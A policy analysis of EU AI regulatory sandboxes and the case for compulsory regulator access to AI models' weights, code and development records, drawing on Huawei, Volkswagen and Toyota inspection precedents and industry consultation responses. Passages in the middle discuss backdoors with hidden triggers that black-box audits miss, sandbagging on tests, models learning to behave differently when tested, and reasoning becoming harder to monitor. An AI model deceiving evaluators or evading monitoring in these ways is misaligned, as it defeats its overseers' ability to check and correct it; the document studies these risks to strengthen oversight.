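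Few EU countries had made much progress on sandboxes when Ahern (2025) charted their preparations in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. According to Marcelin, in August 2025 Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced nothing (these figures account for 26 of the 27 members). Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines help other companies, but they don't show how well the safeguards on those 12 systems worked.

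Germany first simulated a regulatory sandbox. The federal network regulator, the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse reported on it in March (Bundesnetzagentur, BfDI and HMD, 2026). According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page, the partners followed two medical AI products and produced a document setting out the high-risk requirements for such devices. The page also describes EUSAiR, an EU-funded programme with room for up to 90 pilot cases between October 2025 and June 2026.

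### What Norway's projects found

Norway has run real projects for longer. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) describes a sandbox that Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, created in 2020 and that takes four projects a year. It deals with the GDPR, the EU data protection law that Norway also applies. Datatilsynet gives a few selected organisations free guidance "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made". Outsiders can therefore read its conclusions, including unfavourable ones, whereas an EU developer will be able to keep its exit report private.

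In one project, NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, wanted a model to predict how long people on sick leave would stay off work, so that its staff could avoid calling unnecessary meetings. The exit report, NAV (2022), covers the legal basis, fairness and explainability. Datatilsynet found that NAV had a legal basis for using AI to support decisions about these meetings. It was less sure that NAV could use personal data to develop the model, since training requires the past records of many people whose cases are closed.

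This distinction matters when developers claim to have handled data lawfully, because an organisation may be entitled to use a model but not to train it on the data it has. Someone who tested only the finished model would not have asked whether the training was lawful. NAV got an answer to that question in time to act on it.

A second project involved Finterai, a start-up that wanted to help banks detect money laundering. A single bank has too few known cases to train a good model, and banks can't simply pool their customers' transactions, because these are personal data. Finterai proposed federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own data and passes on the updated weights. Datatilsynet explains that this lets banks learn from one another without sharing customer data.

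Federated learning doesn't fully remove the privacy risk, because an attacker can sometimes recover details of the training data from a model's weights. A regulator who has worked through a case like this will know to ask about that risk the next time a developer claims that the data never left the bank. Supporters of sandboxes have this kind of learning in mind, and it is hard to get from a questionnaire.

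Other projects exposed problems in the law itself. The company Simplifai and NVE, Norway's water and energy directorate, asked whether public bodies could use machine learning to sort and archive e-mails. According to Datatilsynet's *Simplifai and NVE, exit report* page, the project recommended new archive legislation and found that public bodies needed much more help writing data protection into their purchasing requirements. Datatilsynet and the financial regulator both used lessons from a project on insurance fraud in a consultation on changing financial law.

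The sandbox run by Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, is fairly cheap. Norway's digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) reports that the sandbox had 7 million kroner in 2023, about 8% of the money available to Datatilsynet. At four projects a year, that is roughly 1.75 million kroner per project.

These projects are good evidence that a sandbox can settle, or at least clarify, questions about the lawful use of data. They are much weaker evidence that anyone handled data as promised, because Datatilsynet works mainly through dialogue with the participants. Its conclusions aren't binding decisions or prior approval, and participants can ignore its advice. None of the projects was designed to measure how often a safeguard fails.

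### Britain, France and Singapore

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened a data protection sandbox in 2019. One of its first participants was Onfido, which verifies people's identity by comparing a selfie with the photo on a document. Onfido used the programme to work on racial bias in its face-matching software and on its legal position when training models on pictures of its clients' customers. This was closer to a test of a safeguard than most of the Norwegian projects, although Onfido still did the measuring itself.

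The French data protection authority, the CNIL, gives participants in its sandbox legal and technical advice for several months without suspending any rules. It devoted its 2023 round to AI in public services. One project was a tool to help staff at the national employment agency advise jobseekers, which raised the question of how much personal information staff should type into a language model.

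Singapore's programme is the most informative about safeguards. In 2025 its digital regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, a body the regulator had set up, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The two later turned this pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The testers found that organisations seldom had suitable test data and had to create it. They also recommended testing an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, because a correct answer can hide a fault earlier in the process. Using one language model to grade another saved time but needed careful human checking.

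These lessons would be useful to any inspector, but they concern applications, mostly built on other companies' models, and the participants helped decide which risks to test. Singapore has no general AI law, so participants faced no AI-specific fines from which the pilot could protect them. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that protection from fines leads companies to disclose more.

### The evidence from finance

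The best-known statistical study of a sandbox covers British financial firms. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche published it in 2020 through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The UK's financial regulator admitted firms to the sandbox in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with similar firms that had not entered, or had not yet done so. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half.

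The study measured investment, not customer losses or product faults, so it can't show that sandboxes make products safer. It does suggest that investors treat admission to a sandbox as good news about a company. That helps the company, but it is a little worrying if the regulator has checked only part of the product.

### Programmes that waive rules

Article 57 protects participants from fines but leaves the rules in force. Some American programmes go further and waive rules. Utah's AI office, set up under a 2024 law, can sign agreements that reduce penalties or exempt a company from particular state requirements. One agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

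A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain licences or permits. The state can't prosecute them for breaking the rules it has waived, but it can't waive the law's central prohibitions. Participants must report every quarter on how the system performs and how they are reducing its risks. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total.

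These programmes can still produce evidence. The review of Doctronic's first renewals gives Utah a count of errors on real patients, which is more than most European exit reports contain. But the programmes mainly exist to let a company do something the rules would otherwise prevent, and a regulator doesn't need to waive any rules to check an existing claim about training data or filters.

The EU is moving partly in the same direction outside the AI Act. On 4 December its member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general. These allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and call for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) described the Commission's non-binding proposal for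 these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

### Who applies, and who doesn't

Sandboxes are voluntary, so a company that knows it trained on stolen data is unlikely to apply. The draft EU criteria further limit who gets in by favouring mature and innovative proposals. Supporters can reply that sandboxes are meant to teach rather than to catch offenders, and that guidance such as Spain's also reaches companies that didn't take part. This is a fair defence of sandboxes as a way to learn, but regulators still can't use them to find out what an unwilling company has done.

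Participants may also present their time in the sandbox as a seal of approval. The draft states that an exit report is not one, and Datatilsynet says the same of its own conclusions, but a customer who sees "tested in the national AI sandbox" on a website won't read the disclaimer. The instruction to take exit reports positively into account adds to the confusion. A report also describes the system as it was during the project, and the developer may have changed its filters since. Publishing every report in full would help, because competitors and journalists could compare the company's advertising with what the authority examined.

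The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, thinks the confusion starts with how governments promote sandboxes. Its policy brief *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* says that presenting them as a compliance booster is a mistake and recommends treating them as a strategic tool for learning.

Countries might also compete for companies by being lenient. Marcelin warns that developers could choose the less strict sandboxes, particularly if some authorities have far fewer resources than others. The Commission has drafted common rules to address this, with shared templates and recognition of results across borders. But recognition could make the problem worse, because a generous exit report from one country would then carry weight in all the others. To prevent this, the rules would need to set a minimum standard for the testing itself, and the draft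 mostly regulates procedure.

The EU's sandboxes also favour small companies. They get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to pay a fee. This is sensible if the aim is to help companies that can't afford specialist lawyers, but it does little to check the claims of the few developers whose models pose the largest risks.

No frontier developer tested its own model in the projects described here. Norway's Datatilsynet lists an exit report on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but the participant was a university that wanted to use it. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox in 2023, but that was a collaboration on methods of testing language models, and no regulator supervised a product before its release.

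Large developers have little reason to apply, because they can afford lawyers and can already get their models tested by arrangement with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The timetable would also be inconvenient for them. Under the draft, selection and the exit report could together take five months, not counting testing, and the largest companies now release new models every few months.

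An EU-level sandbox would be the most natural place to test an AI assistant's safeguards. The AI Office could test the assistant's filters and monitoring together with its model before release, when the Office's compulsory powers are uncertain. But Article 57, the AI Act's sandbox provision, covers AI systems, while the duty to reduce systemic risks falls on developers of models. It is unclear whether a company that took its assistant through the sandbox would be protected from a fine over the underlying model. Unless the Commission clarifies this, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to stay out.

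## The case for compulsory access to code, models and records

Regulatory sandboxes cover only the companies that apply. To check the others, a regulator needs the power to demand access. Supporters of that power have to show that inspecting a company internally reveals things that external testing of its product would miss. Casper and colleagues made the fullest case for this in 2024. They wrote about external audits in general, but most of their reasoning applies equally to regulators.

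### What outside testing misses

A language model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs. An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter. Sensible guesses find common failures but are much less likely to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is an odd string of 12 characters, the auditor could ask a million ordinary questions and see nothing wrong.

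A single bad answer to a query proves that a system has a fault, but auditors can't rule out faults, however many queries they run, unless they make assumptions about the inputs they haven't tried.

Casper and colleagues note that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A hiring tool might score men and women equally on the auditor's test applications but treat them differently when the applications look unlike the test set. A developer that knows the test cases can make this worse by correcting the system's answers only on those cases. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because its stated reasons are as unreliable as its chain of thought.

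Black-box results also do little to help a developer fix a fault. The developer's main remedy is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may not fix the cause. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

### What white-box access adds

Researchers develop many black-box attacks by calculating a white-box attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then trying it on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came about this way. An auditor with the closed model's weights could calculate attacks on it directly, and would probably find more.

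White-box access also allows latent-space attacks, which have no black-box equivalent. As a model processes a message, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers. The auditor alters those numbers instead of the message and checks whether a small alteration produces the forbidden behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger for a backdoor, because the altered numbers may put the model in the state that the trigger would have caused. This is a harder test for a model to pass than a list of prompts.

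These attacks can cause false alarms, because an alteration may put the model in a state that no real message could produce. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the evidence that resistance to these attacks carries over to ordinary inputs was also limited mainly to image models.

The evidence on language models has improved since then, but it still comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). White-box access would probably reveal more about the leading commercial models too, but they found that no outside evaluator had piloted these methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

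### What development records add

Suppose a filter misses a tenth of requests for help with biological weapons. An inspector can estimate that rate by testing, but needs the company's records to find out whether staff already knew it, why they chose the filter's threshold, and whether anyone argued for a stricter one. In the EU, the answers could determine whether the company is fined, because a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach.

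Casper and colleagues expect records to change behaviour as well. A developer that must document its choices, and knows an auditor will read the documents, has more reason to avoid shortcuts. Auditors can also use records to decide what to test. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, the auditor can test for biases they might have passed on. An auditor who has the weights from before and after a repair, and the data used to make it, can check whether it worked. And an auditor who has read the internal test results can use the available time to test something the company didn't.

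Companies write their own records, though, and staff who expect an inspector may write less down or move awkward discussions to the phone. Interviews can recover some of the missing information, but an inspector can't easily tell when something was never written down.

### Stating the access, and requiring it

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should state what access they had and which methods they used. Sample conclusions from Brundage and colleagues show why. After a limited audit, the auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a deeper one, the auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. If the company's press release says only "independently audited" in either case, customers can't tell which kind of audit it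 was.

Casper and colleagues think a weak audit can be worse than none, because it creates trust that the evidence doesn't support. They also worry that black-box audits will become the accepted standard simply because they came first.

It is possible to support deep access without making it compulsory. Brundage and colleagues want companies to allow much deeper access, but they would make audits more common largely through government purchasing, insurance and the accreditation of auditors. The case for compulsion rests on companies' incentives. Deep access can expose weak performance, poor risk management and evidence that others could use in court, so companies with something to hide have the strongest reason to refuse it.

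Voluntary access can also stop without notice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena allows that both decisions may have been made in good faith. But the institute could not require access, and the company could withdraw its commitment to outside evaluators just as easily.

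### How much access, and to what

A regulator with the power to demand everything would still have to decide what to ask for. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Each level includes the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; helpful-only versions; chains of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; probabilities of each word; the filters' responses | Internal computations; direct tests of the filters |
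| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; how well the filters perform | Detailed test methods; settings for tools | Full internal test reports; breakdown of the data; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

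They think companies could offer the second level today, and parts of it have precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses.

One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives each word needs fewer samples to reach a firm result, which saves time. But full documentation is of little use to someone who has only a week to read it, and an evaluator who has the whole dataset but can only send queries to the model can still miss a backdoor.

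The scheme is sensible but partly circular, because the right level depends on how much more capable the new model is, which is one of the things the evaluation is meant to establish. In practice, the developer's own tests would probably determine how closely outsiders could check them. A regulator could avoid this by starting at the second level for any new flagship model and relaxing the requirement later.

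Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware, rather than a single model. A company runs many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who inspected only the public chatbot might correctly find it well controlled but miss a riskier system used only by staff. The auditor might also approve a product's filters even though its weights sit on a poorly protected server, from which a thief could take the model without any filters. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

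They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the next level $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. These are modest sums for a company that trains frontier models. Finding skilled people to do the work may be harder than paying for it.

### Huawei: ten years of reading the code

Britain has tried something close to continuous inspection. In 2010, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened a centre in Oxfordshire under an arrangement with the British government, which was worried about the company's role in the country's networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the people who worked there needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of work, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every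 year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. The staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, and the security agency attributed them to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

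However, the centre could not show that the code it was reading was the code running in British networks. Equipment runs a binary, a file that a compiler produces from the source code programmers write. To check that the binary matched the source code, the centre had to build a product from the source code and compare the result with Huawei's binary. Huawei's build process made this very hard because some of its tools produced different output from the same source, its build computers contained leftovers from earlier products, and components with the same version number differed. By early 2018, the centre had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version.

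The security agency had first demanded better version control in 2010. The centre described many of the problems in a 2016 report, and Huawei rejected the findings.

Huawei then made some progress. In 2020 it supplied eight builds whose source code the centre could link to the deployed product, and it fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). But the board saw no overall improvement in software quality. Inspection was good at getting individual faults found and fixed, but much less effective at changing how the company worked.

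Huawei also kept some practical control over the inspection. Hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020, although the board found that this did no harm. A contractual matter limited the security agency's choice of products for the centre to examine.

In July 2020, the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027 because of new American sanctions. The security agency feared the sanctions would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some products.

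### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

Regulators measured a car's emissions while its wheels turned on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software compared the time and distance travelled with that pattern. When they didn't match, the software treated the car as being on the road and relaxed the pollution controls, which let some cars emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that 11 million vehicles had the software, as Scientific American reported.

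Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* explains that US regulators already required carmakers to list every device that changes how the emission controls work, but Volkswagen left out the one it used to cheat emissions tests. The European Commission's recent request for lists of containment breaches has the same weakness, because a company can leave breaches out.

Researchers at West Virginia University first noticed the problem without seeing any code. They drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. Researchers later found the cause in the code. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked from firmware, the compiled software in the engine computer, and from technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared online. They wrote a program to search 926 firmware versions spanning eight years and found potential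 defeat devices in 406 of them. They also found a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code for both defeat devices and that the carmakers had switched them on. Carmakers adapted Bosch's software by changing constants, the stored values that set how it behaved, so the same code could be harmless in one car and act as a defeat device in another. An inspector who read the code but not these values could have found the defeat function without knowing which cars used it.

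Reading the code might not have stopped the fraud, although supporters of access sometimes cite the case as proof that it would have. The researchers already knew the design of the device that the search program looked for, whereas an inspector before the scandal would have had to notice one suspicious function in a very large program. Contag and colleagues say that checking software for deliberate cheating by its manufacturer is harder than looking for ordinary bugs.

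Better testing can also reveal a lot without access to code. *Catching defeat devices*, by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious emission controls through vehicle tests alone and demonstrates it on two Mercedes cars. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the legal limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan.

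But those road tests didn't settle whether the carmakers had broken the law, because the companies said their devices fell under legal exemptions. To judge that claim, a regulator has to know exactly which conditions turn the controls down. The most direct way to find out is to read the code and its settings.

### Toyota: two reviews, two conclusions

In 2010, after many complaints that Toyota cars had accelerated on their own, the US government asked NASA to examine the electronics. NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the work and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. They found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous incidents, but cautioned that this did not prove such a fault impossible.

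Lawyers for crash victims then obtained access to the code through the courts. Michael Barr, an expert in the software that controls machines, studied it with colleagues in a secure room for well over a year. In 2013 he testified at an Oklahoma trial over a crash that killed a passenger in a 2005 Camry. He said that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safety checks would not always catch the failure. He also testified that Toyota had told NASA the memory could detect and correct such errors, when in that model it couldn't. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

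Barr's review doesn't simply refute NASA's. Barr was working for the plaintiffs, Toyota disputed the findings, and nobody could show that the fault had occurred in that crash. The two teams' questions also differed somewhat, with NASA looking for a cause of the reported incidents and Barr looking for ways the software could fail. Still, a regulator should be wary of a time-limited review that finds nothing, particularly if the reviewers took the company's word for something they could have checked.

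### What carries over to AI

The company's own account was unreliable in all three cases. Huawei dismissed findings that turned out to be right, Volkswagen left the device off its list, and Toyota, if Barr was correct, misdescribed its hardware. This is the precedents' strongest argument for compulsory access, and it applies regardless of how the technology works.

Matching the inspected version to the deployed one is also difficult with AI. Weights are a fixed file, so an inspector can confirm that two copies are identical much more easily than the Oxfordshire centre could rebuild Huawei's software. It is harder to confirm that the company is serving customers with that file and the filters the inspector saw. An AI company can also change its filters in an afternoon, while a telecoms operator may run the same equipment for years.

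The Volkswagen case applies less closely to AI. Its engineers used explicit conditions and stored values to detect emissions tests, and an expert could find these. A language model can learn during training to behave differently when tested, possibly without anyone at the company knowing, and then neither the code nor the records will show it. White-box methods might detect this behavior, but the more reliable lesson from the car industry is to use tests that the company can't predict and that look like ordinary use. The EU's rules on cover identities for inspecting high-risk systems would help with this.

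All the precedents took far longer than the week that some AI evaluators have had. The Huawei centre had nearly 40 specialists working all year. Barr could spend so long on the Camry because the code of a 2005 car doesn't change. An AI model may be out of date before such a long investigation ends, so a regulator would need either inspectors who stay at the company or a rule requiring developers to keep old weights, filter settings and logs.

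The biggest difference is that nobody can read a model's learned behaviour from code. Britain's inspectors could point to a default password and Barr to a missing protection, but a model's weights contain no such line. The three cases therefore support access to the software around a model and to the company's records more strongly than they support access to the weights. The case for access to the weights depends on the technical evidence about white-box testing, which is promising but newer.

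### The choices behind the word "safe"

Martino Lena criticises the EU's approach because a regulator with access to every file might still be judging developers by the developers' own definitions. She accepts that access is necessary, but argues that developers also make value judgements about what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these choices as judgements, so the choices tend to look like technical details.

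Her first example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether the model was capable of the task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes because it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. The choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but a reader could easily mistake it for a routine detail of method. The second example is harder to defend as only a question of method. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway, and said that it would not accept any further loss. Deciding how much loss is acceptable requires a judgment that better science can't supply, even if it measures the loss more precisely.

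Vague commitments are also a problem, because inspectors can't determine whether a company has kept them, even with full access. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many such commitments in 12 companies' published safety policies. It scored the policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%, though the exact scores depend on the choice and weighting of criteria.

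Martino Lena's remedy is a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the points where a developer has to make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The developer would have to state its decision at each point and the principles behind it. The Office could compare developers, ask why one was an outlier, and challenge its reasoning, but it wouldn't prescribe the decision. If one company counted refusals as successes and another as failures, for example, anyone could see that their test scores weren't comparable. She suggests adding the scheme to the next version of the EU's code of practice.

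The idea is cheap and exposes few secrets, but it could produce a lot of boilerplate, as the EU's required summaries of training data often have. The code is voluntary, so a developer might decline to sign it. And if every developer accepts the same loss of monitoring, comparing them won't make any of them stand out, and the Office will have to decide for itself whether the loss is too great.

The taxonomy would not replace access either. A developer could declare that it counts refusals as successes and then count only some of them. An inspector would need the test transcripts and the code that scored them to catch this.

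## The case for limiting access, and the replies to it

Software companies made their most detailed case against deep access in April 2026, when the European Commission was taking comments on its draft rules for evaluating general-purpose models. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) gives the view of a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and BSA (2026) gives the view of a group representing business software companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere.

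Both associations accept that the AI Office may test a model through an API. BSA would also allow joint testing, or secure computing environments in which the developer keeps custody of the weights. They object to the broader access that the draft proposed. The Commission changed some of the procedure before adopting the rules in July, but kept nearly all the access it had proposed.

| Draft of March 2026 | What the associations wanted | Final rules |
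|---|---|---|
| Access to source code, weights and whatever employees can reach | API access first; no weights; no "all levels" of employee access | All kept, but access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Power to make developers switch off logging | Remove it | Kept |
| At least 14 days to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
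| No formal way to object to an expert | A right to object | Developers may submit reasoned observations |
| Commission decides how to receive real-time data | Consult the developer | Commission may invite proposals |
| Written replies only | A right to an oral hearing | Written replies only |

### Trade secrets

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it or have easy access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model easily meet these conditions. A list of public websites that every developer copies might not, and weights that anyone can download don't. *Transparent AI* (2023), an article on the disclosure duties in the proposed AI Act, notes more generally that some technical details of AI systems don't qualify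 for protection and that the protection has exceptions.

A document can remain a trade secret after a regulator has read it, as long as the regulator keeps it confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*) requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The confidentiality duty does not apply in certain cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

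Margoni and King (2026) read the Act as deliberately sharing sensitive material with a narrow audience under confidentiality, while giving the public what it needs to hold companies to account. On this view, trade secrecy is a reason to control who sees a document but only a weak reason to keep it from the regulator.

CCIA Europe draws a stronger conclusion from the words "strictly necessary" and wants the rules to say that access to a model is a last resort. But the Act doesn't make access a last resort when the AI Office is investigating systemic risks, so the rule would add a condition that legislators left out. The Office should still have to explain why it needs the weights when querying the model might be enough, and Article 78 already gives a developer grounds to ask for that explanation.

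Some critics think Article 78 protects companies too much. A writer on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that regulators face a high and undefined threshold, and that a company can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. The post quotes wording that isn't in the final article, and it treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure when the phrase limits what authorities may request. But the worry about blanket claims of secrecy is reasonable. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission can now require a company to justify its claim for each document, or part of one, and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

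CCIA Europe's best point about secrets is that a company may need more time to object before the Commission discloses its documents. Suppose the Commission investigates one developer and collects documents from a competitor. The accused developer has a right to defend itself, so its outside lawyers and experts may see the competitor's documents without redactions. They can't be the developer's employees, they may not pass the contents on, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or another company in the same markets within three years. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but if it decides to disclose something that a company considers secret, the company has only one week to object. CCIA Europe wanted extensions for large or complex sets of documents, which seems fair when the documents might include source code.

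Public disclosure is a different matter, as a dispute in California shows. A state law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that forcing it to reveal them would take its property without compensation. It also raised free speech objections. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule the law constitutional.

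The Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, which makes it harder to believe that a high-level summary destroys a business. xAI's argument also depends on competitors reading the information, so it has much less force against letting a regulator read a dataset in confidence.

Some material is more sensitive than the rest, even when an inspector sees it in confidence. In *Trade secrets in the AI era*, the lawyer Maienza writes that an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains its systems rather than in source code. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. So an inspector should probably be more careful with training recipes than with the code that routes messages to a filter, although the law mentions source code but not recipes.

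### Theft through the inspector

A thief who obtains the weights of a leading model can run it without filters and fine-tune it for any purpose. BSA cites a 2024 report in which the research organisation RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack the security around a developer's weights, and warns that state-backed spies and organised criminals want the weights. It also sees a contradiction in the rules, which require developers both to guard the weights closely and to give outsiders access.

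Inspectors can have access without receiving a copy, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. An inspector could run white-box tests on the developer's own servers, under the same controls as its engineers, and technical measures can restrict what the inspector takes away. BSA accepts this in its own proposal for secure environments. If a developer already trusts many engineers with the weights, letting a few vetted inspectors work beside them adds little risk, while sending the weights to a government server would add a lot.

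Even if everyone is careful, each additional person with access is someone a spy could recruit. This objection counts to some degree against all access to the weights of closed models. It supports using that access sparingly, for questions that other evidence can't answer. It hardly applies to models whose weights are already public.

BSA also points out that the EU's code of practice doesn't require developers to give model weights to outside evaluators, and thinks the Commission should follow the same standard. But the code mostly concerns evaluations developers arrange themselves. A regulator investigating a suspected breach has more reason to doubt what the developer chooses to show.

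Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, answers the industry on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. His main example is METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR said its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. This example supports access beyond ordinary queries, but not necessarily access to the weights, because a developer can share a model's chain of thought without sharing its weights.

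Both associations object to the power to switch off logging. CCIA Europe says it conflicts with the Act's duty to protect the most capable models from theft. BSA adds that without logs, a developer can't check that inspectors used their access only for the stated purpose. Uuk defends the power, because a developer that can watch the tests could adapt its model to them. All three arguments have merit, and the associations propose sensible compromises. BSA suggests a logging protocol that both sides agree on, and CCIA Europe suggests controlled environments that keep the logs running. A neutral party could, for example, hold the logs and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

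BSA wants the power to "modify system state" limited to inspection because it fears that inspectors could change a live model while customers are using it. But inspectors need to change settings to test each safeguard separately, and they can do this on a copy in a test environment, which protects customers just as well.

Finally, CCIA Europe worries that an expert who evaluates several competing developers could leak one company's secrets to another. It asked for mandatory security checks and a duty to delete data when an expert's contract ends. The final rules require the Commission to assess an expert's security protocols before appointing them, and extend Article 78's cybersecurity and deletion duties to experts. They don't stop one expert from evaluating competitors, though banning this would make it harder to judge all developers by the same standard.

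### Evidence for someone else's lawsuit

Developers may worry less about the regulator than about plaintiffs' lawyers who could later use its findings in lawsuits. An inspection of training data could show that a company copied thousands of novels, and an inspection of safeguards could uncover a memo in which an engineer warned that a filter was failing.

Legislators intended some of this exposure. Margoni and King note that, according to the AI Act's preamble, one purpose of the public training summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. While the code of practice was still in draft, The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act* reported that creators who found their work in a dataset might be able to seek compensation, although courts were still testing this. The Act doesn't give copyright holders the datasets, so an authority that shared the datasets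 with them would go beyond what legislators chose.

A regulator's inspection also creates less evidence than companies may fear. An engineer's memo exists whether or not an inspector reads it, and a court can order the company to produce it, as courts have already done with training data. The inspection adds only the regulator's conclusions and the company's written answers.

Under the Commission's rules, anyone who obtains documents from its case file may use them only in that case or in related court and administrative cases about the AI Act. A competitor defending itself against a fine therefore can't use another company's documents in a copyright suit. In 2024 the Commission extended a presumption of confidentiality to files from proceedings under two other digital laws, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. If it treats AI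 Act files the same way, an author's lawyer will also have trouble obtaining them through a public request.

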